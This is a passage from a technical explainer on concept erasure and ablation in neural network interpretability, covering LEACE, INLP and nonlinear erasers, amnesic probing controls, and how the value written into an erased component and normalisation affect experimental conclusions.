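A two-coordinate example shows what whitening achieves. Both coordinates have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.8, and the concept correlates only with the first, so the class means differ only along $(1, 0)$. Orthogonal erasure sets the first coordinate to zero, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The mean squared edit is the variance of the first coordinate, which is 1.

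LEACE whitens $(2, 1)$ to about $(2.24, 0)$. In the whitened space, the concept's direction is about $(0.89, -0.45)$. Projecting it out leaves about $(0.45, 0.89)$, which unwhitens to $(0.8, 1)$. In general, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear guess of the first coordinate from the second. Because the second coordinate doesn't correlate with the concept, the guess doesn't either. The edit changes the first coordinate only by the error of the guess, which has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

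The same edit takes one line to compute. Orthogonal projection measures the component along $(1, 0)$ and subtracts it along $(1, 0)$. LEACE measures along $(1, -0.8)$, which gives $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, and subtracts that amount along $(1, 0)$. Because these two directions differ, LEACE's projection is called oblique.

Checking that the erased directions have a component of zero at the next layer works only for hooks that apply an orthogonal projection. LEACE leaves a component of 0.8 along $(1, 0)$ in the example, so a LEACE hook can be checked by applying the eraser a second time, which should change nothing.

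An oblique projection can also make a vector longer. Here, $(0, 2)$ becomes $(1.6, 2)$. When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer in sequence, the vectors at some layers of some models grew until the program returned invalid numbers. They solved this by mixing LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix, just enough to stop the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still makes the class means equal.

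### When the choice between linear erasers matters

For some purposes, the choice between these erasers makes no difference. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections send the same directions to zero, a linear classifier retrained after either one makes the same predictions, provided its training loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. In the two-coordinate case, orthogonal erasure produces $(0, h_2)$ and LEACE produces $(0.8h_2, h_2)$. Both results depend only on $h_2$, so a retrained classifier can make up for the difference.

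An erasure experiment doesn't retrain the later layers, so this difference affects what they compute. A layer that uses the first coordinate receives zero in one case and a good estimate of the missing number in the other. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results for BERT suggest how much this can matter. Before erasure, the model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. After they erased the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy was 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE. A researcher who used the drop in accuracy to measure how much BERT relies on part of speech would get a larger estimate with mean projection than with LEACE.

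LEACE keeps the edit small on average, but it doesn't account for which parts of the activation matter for the task. SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, adds the condition that the covariance between the activations and a chosen second label stay exactly the same. They suggest using it, for example, to remove gender bias from a model while keeping grammatical gender. The researcher has to specify in advance what to protect, and the method works only if that information doesn't lie entirely in the directions to be erased.

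LEACE remains a standard tool. Pont and Garth (2026) use it in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* to measure how much two concepts overlap. They score each concept by how much better a probe predicts it than a constant guess does, erase one concept with LEACE, and record the share of the other concept's score that disappears.

### Readers and data outside the guarantee

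A nonlinear classifier may still be able to recover a linearly guarded concept. Suppose nouns have the values 2 and −2 along some axis, and verbs 1 and −1. Both classes average zero, so LEACE doesn't change these values. But a classifier can separate the classes perfectly by computing the absolute value, which takes an MLP only two ReLU units, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with GloVe, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, but a small MLP still reached 85.0%.

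The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they could in principle use nonlinear traces of a concept that a linear eraser leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure may be enough in practice, because much interpretability research has found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. Each attention and MLP block also starts by multiplying its normalised input by a matrix, which is a linear operation. But the normalisation before this step and the operations after it are nonlinear, so an experiment has to test whether a given model uses nonlinear traces of a given concept.

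The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. Class means that are equal on the fitting sample will differ slightly on new text, and may differ a lot on text of another kind. Even in the fitting sample, they can differ within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses alone. Similarly, an eraser fitted on all words to remove part of speech may leave nouns and verbs distinguishable within a subset such as words that end in "-ing".

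### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

To protect against every possible classifier, the edited vectors must be statistically independent of the concept, so that nouns and verbs have the same distribution and not just the same mean. Much recent work on this goal uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers erase gender from a model's representation of each biography, then test how well newly trained classifiers predict gender and profession. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, LEACE reduced a linear classifier to chance on gender, while a retrained classifier's accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 78.1%.

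Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also use an orthogonal projection, but their method, LEOPARD, searches for one that makes the classes' distributions match, according to a measure that is zero only when the distributions are identical. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions brought a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender close to chance, but profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points.

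*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of small networks. Each one further reduces the statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept, so the researcher can track how much accuracy on other tasks is lost at each step. After the best earlier methods in their comparison, nonlinear classifiers could still predict the concept 8 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator brought them close to chance, but the loss of accuracy on other tasks varied with the model. When Obliviator was given profession labels, accuracy at predicting profession from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model dropped only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the lost accuracy mostly reflects how a particular model has tied gender to profession, and not necessarily a link in the world. Skewed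 fitting data also increased the loss of accuracy.

The erasure method that so far loses the least other information comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to compress each activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can drop the concept but must still keep everything else.

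| Method, on BERT's representations | Gender accuracy, nonlinear classifier | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No erasure (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator without profession labels (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 61% |
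| Encoder and decoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

The papers trained their own classifiers, so small differences between their figures mean little. Always guessing the more common gender scores about 53.5%.

Erasing a concept unavoidably removes some other information when the two overlap. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the edited vector contains no information about the concept $A$, it can share at most $H(X \mid A)$ bits with the original vector $X$, where $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $A$ is known. For an activation with eight equally likely states, four for nouns and four for verbs, the limit is two of the original three bits. This limit can't always be reached. Simai and colleagues prove that their method keeps everything but the concept, assuming that the decoder's reconstruction is perfect, that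 the code is fully independent of the concept, and that the concept is independent of all the other information. Part of speech violates the last assumption, because knowing that a word is "door" makes it almost certain that it is a noun.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the other information in the activation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would require breaking the encryption.

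In an erasure experiment, the later layers also have to run on the edited vector, and they can only use vectors in the format they learned. Profession accuracy does not test whether they can use it. LEOPARD's output is in the right format, but it lacks 618 of the 768 dimensions. The encoders of Obliviator and of Simai and colleagues produce vectors in a new space, which a new classifier can be trained to use but the model's own layers cannot. Simai and colleagues' decoder can turn these vectors back into activations, but only if the researcher supplies a value for the concept. The model then receives an activation for a noun or a verb, rather than one with no part of speech, so the edit is closer to steering than to erasure. Supplying the same value for every word would make the concept uninformative, but the activations would still contain any errors the decoder introduces.

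## Whether the concept, and only the concept, was removed

An eraser is guaranteed to hide a concept only from one class of classifiers, and only on the data used to fit the eraser, so researchers have to measure in each experiment whether it removed the concept and what else it removed.

### Refitting the probe

A common version of the experiment projects out a single probe direction and measures how far task accuracy falls. Jiang tested whether this projection removes the concept at all, using small models trained on three artificial tasks. In Parity, the model takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it takes a string of brackets and outputs the nesting depth, from 0 to 10. In $S_3$, it tracks how a series of swaps and rotations has rearranged three objects.

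If the edit had removed the answer, a probe refitted afterward would do worse than the original. For a transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the edit. For a Mamba model on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Jiang ran this check on 60 trained models, and in 58 of them the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

Suppose the activation contains the answer $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a refitted probe can get $y$ from the second coordinate, which is a redundant copy, meaning a second encoding of the concept in the same activation that the edit did not change. Task accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate, although $y$ is still in the activation. If they use the second, the output stays the same, even though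 the model may depend entirely on $y$.

Jiang found that deleting the probe's direction on Dyck reduced task accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and $S_3$, the deletion reduced task accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. A large drop shows that later layers use something in that direction, but Jiang calls this fragility to one coordinate and distinguishes it from needing the concept.

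A linear probe for the 11 Dyck classes has weights that span ten directions, and even after all ten were removed, a refitted probe recovered its accuracy. *LEACE* proved that linear erasure requires the classes to have equal means, but a trained probe's weights need not point along the differences between the means, so removing them can leave the means unequal. On Parity, mean projection would have made the means equal on the fitting data by removing one direction, but Jiang's probes used logistic regression, which generally finds a different direction.

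A refitted probe can also score too low. If the researcher trains a linear probe on the same activations used to fit the LEACE eraser, it finds nothing, even if the concept remains in activations from new text. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) avoided this by using separate data for each step. They collected activations from three chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters while the models followed opposite instructions, for example to be sycophantic or not. For each model and trait, they fitted the eraser on 120 activations, trained the new probe on 40 others, and tested it on another 40.

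Before erasure, the probe distinguished the two instructions with a balanced accuracy of 0.893, where chance is 0.5. Its accuracy was still 0.663 after LEACE and 0.669 after 20 rounds of INLP. The small sample is a likely reason, since 120 activations give only a rough estimate of the class means when each vector has 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions.

The same experiment included an edit that shrinks directions without deleting any. A new probe trained after the edit scored 0.893, the same as on the raw activations. This is expected, because a new probe can use larger weights to make up for the shrinking. The matching scores are weak evidence by themselves, though, because the squared size of the edit was only about 0.1% of the activations' variance at the setting tested.

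### Removing every direction a probe can use

Jiang's next step was to run INLP until no linear probe beat chance, or until the procedure had removed 100 of the 128 directions in the small models' activations. Jiang then deleted the whole subspace inside the running model and computed the relative drop,

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the edit}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

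which is 0 if the model loses nothing and 1 if it falls to chance. For comparison, Jiang deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

Deleting the subspace instead of a single direction reversed the result for Parity and $S_3$. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, deleting the subspace caused a drop of between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces. Deleting one direction had caused almost no drop because redundant copies remained.

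Two larger pretrained models, which Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, gave a similar result. Erasure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by 0.024 and 0.013. But the erasure was only partial. Jiang stopped at 256 directions in the 768-dimensional activations, when refitted probes still averaged 0.538 for Pythia and 0.635 for Mamba. Across both models and two tasks, the probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang therefore treats the drops in accuracy as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The drops also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

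One small Mamba model on Parity gave the opposite result. INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to bring the refitted probe down to 0.514, and the model lost no accuracy. But this was the last layer, after which a model of this kind normally just rescales the vector and applies a linear output head. If this one does too, the head is a linear classifier that still gets parity from the edited activations, so the refitted probe missed something, and the result doesn't show that the model can do without linearly readable parity at that layer. A faint trace of parity with the right sign would be enough for the head, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and a probe with a penalty on large weights may not pick up a trace that small. A probe at chance is evidence about only one training procedure, so it is worth comparing with what the model's own output layer can do.

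A single-direction test can also fail because the activations barely vary along that direction. Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To use the probe on the original activations, they divide each of its weights by $\sigma_i$ too. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two uncorrelated standardised coordinates, whose original standard deviations were 10 and 0.1. The weights become proportional to 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies. Projecting it out removes about 0.02% of the variance.

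Jiang draws no conclusion from deleting a single probe direction unless the variance of the activations along it is at least three times the variance along random directions. In most models the ratio was in the tens, but in the pretrained Mamba on Parity it averaged 1.0. Deleting the probe's direction in that model lowered relative accuracy by only 0.02%, while erasing the larger subspace lowered it by 89%, so the small drop did not show that the model ignores parity.

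### Random directions as a control

Deleting many directions makes the opposite error more likely, because almost any large deletion harms a model. Elazar and colleagues designed the two controls in amnesic probing to catch this error. One deletes an equal number of random directions, and the other restores the correct labels.

"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to erase six kinds of grammatical or semantic label from BERT's last layer, just before the model predicts a word. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

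| Erased label | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency (a word's grammatical relation, such as subject) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
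| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure across the six kinds of label (0.085), which is the paper's best-known finding. Erasure did clearly more harm than random deletion for named entities and both sets of part-of-speech tags. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, because random deletion alone lowered performance by 82 points.

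BERT's errors are further evidence that the erasure removed part of speech. In a second test, Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted, so BERT had to infer it from context. In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT proposed a noun or verb 200 times before they erased the 12 tags and 3,982 times afterwards. In one case it changed its prediction from "and" to "rotate". Accuracy on determiners fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random deletion left it at 83.5%. Accuracy on nouns, where part of speech narrows the choice much less, fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. A model that has lost part of speech should make errors like these, and general damage would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

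### The 2025 re-test

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the main test with three erasers. For dependency labels, starting from a clean accuracy of 94.12%, they found the following.

| Eraser | Directions removed | After erasure | After random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

All three methods removed most of the information a linear probe could detect. Probe accuracy on dependency labels fell from about 76% to 9.7% after INLP and to 14.3% after each of the other two. Always guessing the most common label gives 11.4%.

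The INLP result doesn't show whether the model relied on dependency labels. Erasing them badly damaged its predictions, but deleting random directions damaged them even more. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and 779 random directions almost certainly span all of them, so the control left nothing in the vector. A model given the same empty vector for every word gives the same answer every time, and that answer evidently scores 4.67%. Elazar and colleagues report exactly 4.67% for masked words too, after deleting 820 random directions. Because the control was already at this floor, erasing the labels could not have scored clearly lower, however much the model relied on them.

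INLP and the random control also deleted different numbers of dimensions, even though they used the same number of directions. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' run on masked words, INLP's 738 directions lowered the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions they occupy) by only 425, because many of the directions were not independent of each other. Random directions are almost always independent, so removing 738 of them leaves about 30 dimensions. A fairer control would lower the rank by the same amount as INLP.

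The result can depend on how long INLP runs. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, the original experiment removed 585 directions and found that erasure did much more damage than random deletion. The re-test needed to remove 765, and random deletion did more damage, leaving accuracy at 4.9%, compared with 14.6% after erasure.

The controls for mean projection and LEACE are informative because they leave the model almost intact. Deleting 41 random directions lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.4 points, whereas deleting the 41 directions that separate the dependency labels lowered it by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The damage therefore depended on which directions were deleted, and the pattern was the same for both sets of part-of-speech tags. The published figures come from a single run, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results.

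These controls still match only the number of directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions that separate labels tend to be among those with more variation. On average, 41 random directions contain about 5% of a 768-dimensional vector's squared length. Mean projection removed roughly 17% to 36%. This estimate comes from the average cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors, which was between 0.80 and 0.91 for the three kinds of label; for an orthogonal projection, its square is the share of squared length that remains. Some of the 14.6 points could therefore have come from the size of the edit. Razdan and Balamurugan's results contain a similar mismatch, with LEACE's edit almost four times as large as deleting one random direction, measured as a share of the activations' variance (0.079 against 0.021).

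Jiang also matched controls by variance, drawing 10,000 random directions for each probe direction and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to it, usually within 20%. In all 32 combinations tested, deleting one of these directions reduced relative accuracy by at most 0.004. So in those models, the amount of variance removed did not explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction. The same control would be worth running on BERT.

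For a large subspace, the random-deletion control is easiest to interpret if it barely lowers accuracy. On Dyck, Jiang's INLP always reached its limit of 100 directions. Erasing them lowered the transformer's relative accuracy by 0.93, but deleting 100 random directions lowered it by 0.59. With only 32 directions, the drops were 0.83 and 0.04, which is far clearer evidence that erasing the concept caused the drop, even though more of the concept remained.

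### Restoring the label

In the second control, Elazar and colleagues appended 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the output layer, with the rest of BERT frozen. If the erasure removed only the label, restoring the label should restore accuracy. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%. For dependency labels it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other information that the model needed. With masked words, restoring dependency labels raised accuracy to only 20.5%, compared with 57.0% in the clean run.

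In the re-test, restoring dependency labels gave 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. Like the random control, this result indicates that INLP does more collateral damage.

A full recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that only the concept was removed. The last two figures are higher than the clean accuracy of 94.1% because the correct labels provide information the model may not have worked out itself. When Elazar and colleagues added labels to unedited vectors and retrained, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the clean run. That higher accuracy is the fairer benchmark, and compared with it, a recovery to 94% could be a loss of several points.

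Retraining also changes the model under test. A new output layer can learn to use information that the original one ignored, including redundant copies. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to alter the output layer to make room for the labels. After mean projection, the altered layer scored 0.2% without labels, compared with 79.5% for the original layer. The rise from 0.2% to 96.8% therefore doesn't measure what the labels contribute. Retraining the output layer on edited vectors without labels would help separate the effect of the labels from that of retraining.

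### How the eraser changes the apparent location

Researchers also use erasure to find out where in a model a concept matters, by editing one layer at a time and looking for the largest effect. Belrose and colleagues did this in *LEACE* with coarse part-of-speech tags in BERT, and the layer they found depended on the eraser. The effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which had only a mild effect up to layer 8. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the activations by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a classifier could still predict the tags after INLP better than by guessing the most common one.

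Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech matters most at layer 11, and that INLP's effect is difficult to attribute to the concept because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions. Their control removed 18 random dimensions, which suits LEACE but is far too few for INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but their control removed as many random directions as INLP did at each layer. After subtracting the control's effect, they too found the largest loss for visible words at layer 11, where it was 41 points. The two studies used different sets of tags, but their agreement suggests that the peak at layer 6 came largely from general damage. For masked words, Elazar and colleagues found that part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the location also depends on the model's task.

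Choosing a layer by probe accuracy is no safer. When Jiang deleted single probe directions from Pythia-160M on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, the last layer, but deletion did the most damage at layer 7. Several layers may also tie for the best probe score. In one set of four Mamba models on Dyck, layers 2 and 3 both allowed perfect decoding. Choosing the layer with the best score led to layer 2 in two models, where deletion lowered performance by 12 to 14%, and layer 3 in the other two, where deletion did not lower it at all. If the four results had been averaged, this difference would have looked like random variation between models. Jiang therefore takes the earliest layer within half a point of the best score.

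### Correlated concepts

A random control can show that the erased directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but not why. In an extreme example, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of Pythia-12B. The model's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, compared with 0.63 under random erasure. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than having no context at all, so the edit must have disrupted something else as well.

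Correlation between concepts is a more common cause and is harder to detect. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position correlates with its grammatical function, so erasing the function may remove some information about position. Word frequency can cause the same problem for part of speech. Suppose one coordinate of the activation records only how common a word is, with an average of 3 for determiners and 1 for nouns. Because the class means differ along this coordinate, any eraser that makes them equal has to change it. Accuracy then falls if the output layer relies on frequency.

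Both standard controls can miss this. Random directions have no particular relation to frequency, so deleting them does little harm, even if the researcher matches their variance. Restoring the part-of-speech label brings back some of the lost accuracy, because a word known to be a determiner is probably a common one. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses part of speech, when it uses only frequency.

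To check this, the researcher can erase word frequency as a control concept, using the same method, and compare the effects on the same predictions. If erasing frequency does as much damage as erasing part of speech, frequency may account for the whole result. The researcher can also fit the part-of-speech eraser only on words of similar frequency, or use SPLICE to preserve the link between the activations and frequency. If the damage persists with either change, frequency is a less likely explanation.

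Erasing the control concept should remove about as much from the activations as erasing the target concept. Elazar and colleagues did not rank their six kinds of label by importance because INLP removed such different amounts for each. A control concept with two classes would be a poor match for a target concept with 45.

An appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from each of BERT's 12 layers. The main measure is how much the edit reduces the distance between minimally contrasting inputs. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced this distance by 9.9%, while a variance-matched random erasure reduced it by 0.1%. Billa also used five tasks to test whether each erasure was specific to its concept, and eight of the 11 checks passed.

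In one of the three failed checks, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences. Its accuracy before erasure was 96.3%, and Billa judges the task too easy to reveal any loss. The second check used a task that should have depended on negation. Erasing negation lowered accuracy at layer 6 from 59% to 45.7%, but improved average performance across the deeper layers. Billa attributes the improvement to the removal of similarities between sentences that had been misleading the model. The third check failed because erasing entailment changed the activations by more than Billa's limit at three of the 12 layers.

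A control concept needs tasks that the model can get wrong, and good reason to think that each task depends on only one of the two concepts. A control also rules out only the alternatives that the researcher tests. If every determiner in the data is common and every noun is rare, no eraser can separate grammar from frequency, so the researcher needs different text.

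## What to write in place of the erased part

Even an eraser that removes exactly the right directions has to leave some number in them. The projection used so far leaves zero along the erased direction $v$. A more general edit writes a value $c$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + c\,v.$$

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Every ablation therefore replaces that output with some other value.

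*LEACE* proves that adding the same constant to every vector never affects linear guardedness, so you can't detect a badly chosen value by refitting a probe. But the later layers were trained on the values that ordinary text produces, and an unusual constant can disrupt them. The value is therefore part of the hypothesis, and "the model does worse without part of speech" means that it does worse than in the clean run when the hook writes that value.

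### Four values and the questions they answer

Researchers mostly replace the erased part with one of four values, whether it is a direction, a neuron or the whole output of an attention head. In the table, $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the component along $v$ over ordinary text, and $a^*$ is the optimal constant.

| Ablation | Value written | Question | Mean squared size of the edit |
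| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do with nothing there, not even the usual level? | $s^2 + m^2$ |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference inputs | Does the model need the part that varies between inputs? | $s^2$ |
| Resample | The value from another input, chosen at random | What happens when the model gets a realistic value that belongs to a different input? | $2s^2$ |
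| Optimal | The constant that minimises the loss after the edit | How well could the model do with no information there about the input? | $s^2 + (a^* - m)^2$ |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over the reference inputs and its deviation from that average on each input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper uses zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

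Resampling a direction replaces the component $h \cdot v$ with $\tilde h \cdot v$, taken from another word's activation $\tilde h$. If the researcher picks the other word at random, its component carries no information about the original word's class, so the class means become equal along $v$. But many nouns now have a component typical of a verb. If the model then performs worse, the cause could be either the loss of class information or the misleading component. Resampling from words of the same class is a useful control because it preserves the class information and changes only what else varies along $v$.

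### Why zero is not neutral

In the earlier example, $h = (2, 1)$ has a component of 2 along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and projecting it out gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. Suppose this component averages 1.5 over ordinary text. A mean-preserving projection writes 1.5 instead of zero:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - 1.5)\,v = (2, 1) - 0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6).$$

Both edits give every word the same component along $v$, but the first moves this vector by 2 and the second by 0.5. The extra 1.5 is the same for every word, so it doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

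Belrose and colleagues proved that, for a given projection, the smallest edit is the one that preserves the mean. Shifting the mean by a vector $d$ adds exactly $\lVert d \rVert^2$ to the mean squared size of the edit, which here is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With several directions, the mean-preserving projection is $h' = h - QQ^\top(h - \mu)$, which changes one line of the hook:

```python
h_new = h - ((h - mu) @ Q) @ Q.T
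```

The check at the input of layer `L+1` should then find the components `mu @ Q` instead of zero.

LEACE's formula preserves the mean, whereas the basic formula for mean projection writes zero in place of the erased part. (Mean projection is named for how it finds its direction.) The two formulas also project at different angles, so comparing them unmodified mixes the effect of the angle with the effect of the value written. Adding the mean back after mean projection's orthogonal projection isolates the effect of the angle.

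*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the most extreme case of a non-zero average. In LLaMA2-7B, an early open-weight model, Sun, Chen and colleagues found up to four numbers in a layer's hidden state that were thousands of times larger than the median. The largest averaged about 2,557 and varied little between texts (standard deviation 141). They edited these numbers once, at the layer where they first appear, then measured perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text) and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

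| Edit to the massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Mean ablation shows that the model depends on massive activations being present but hardly uses their variation, so they work like a constant built into the network. Zero ablation alone would suggest instead that they contain information vital to every prediction. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the test on more models and found that removing massive activations harms some of them but not others, so researchers can't assume the same result for a new model.

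The mean also depends on which tokens and texts the researcher averages over. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An average over all positions is far too small for those tokens, so writing it there would do much the same damage as writing zero. The researcher can compute a separate mean for each position, or leave the first tokens out of both the average and the edit. If every reference prompt has the same format, the mean keeps whatever the prompts have in common, including information about the task.

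### Normalisation enlarges what remains

Normalisation scales up whatever is left after an edit shortens the vector. In the example, the original vector has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the zeroed one has length 1.00. The component that was not erased, along $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, is 1 in both vectors. If the next normalisation scales each vector to length one, the block receives the following values.

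| Vector | Length | Component along $u$ after normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, $(2, 1)$ | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Zeroed, $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean-preserving, $(1.7, 0.6)$ | 1.80 | 0.55 |

After zeroing, the next block receives $u$ at more than twice its usual strength, even though the hook didn't edit $u$. Any change in the output could come from this gain. Rescaling the edited vector to its original length doesn't help, because normalisation removes the overall scale.

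In a model with hundreds of dimensions, the effect is usually smaller. If an edit removes a share $p$ of a vector's squared length, a normalisation step right after it multiplies the rest by about $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. Mean projection removed roughly 17% to 36% in the BERT experiments, which would scale up the rest by 10% to 25%. Deleting 41 random directions removes about 5%, which would scale up the rest by under 3%. A random control with the same number of directions therefore doesn't control for normalisation.

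One remedy is to hold the normalisation divisor at its value from the clean run. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recommends this control for edits that delete a component, because the boost normalisation gives to what remains is also one source of self-repair. Writing an enlarged value from the opposite class can have the opposite effect, making the vector longer so that normalisation shrinks everything else.

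### Separating the gain from the missing direction

Another remedy is to replace the erased part with a vector of equal size in a different direction. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, did this in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The erased part lay along the residual stream's average over ordinary text, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

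Each hidden unit in an MLP has a gate, a nonlinear function that lets a signal through when its input is high enough. In Phi-2, most gates are off most of the time. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along its mean direction at layer 10, the share of gates with an activation above 0.5 rose about ninefold from roughly 1%. This component might normally keep the gates off. Or removing it might have reduced the stream's norm, so that normalisation amplified the rest and pushed more gates over their thresholds.

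To distinguish these explanations, Tuomi took the component $x \cdot \hat m$ at each position and wrote it along another direction $\hat c$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m + (x \cdot \hat m)\,\hat c.$$

This keeps the stream's length, and so the gain, about the same as in the clean run.

| Written in place of the mean direction | Cosine with the mean direction | Increase in share of active gates | KL divergence from the clean run |
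| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 8.45 points | 0.516 |
| A random direction, same size | 0.01 | 7.78 points | 0.484 |
| Layer 18's mean direction, same size | 0.94 | 0.27 points | 0.004 |

Restoring the length with a random direction hardly reduced the damage, but restoring it with a direction close to the original removed almost all the damage. So most of the damage came from losing this particular direction, and little came from the gain.

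The result in the second row is unlikely to come from two effects cancelling out, with the restored length helping and the random vector doing harm. In another of Tuomi's controls, subtracting the same amount along a random direction, with the mean direction left in place, gave a KL divergence of only 0.022 at that layer. Some wrong directions do more harm, though. When Tuomi shuffled the coordinates of the mean direction and wrote the component along the result, the divergence was 0.950, almost twice that of removal.

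The gain was also small to begin with. Through most of the model, the mean was 33% to 44% as long as the stream, so removing it would shorten a typical vector by only 6% to 10%, compared with 55% in the toy edit. Tuomi ran the replacement test at one layer of one model, and an eraser that removes most of the stream could produce a much larger gain.

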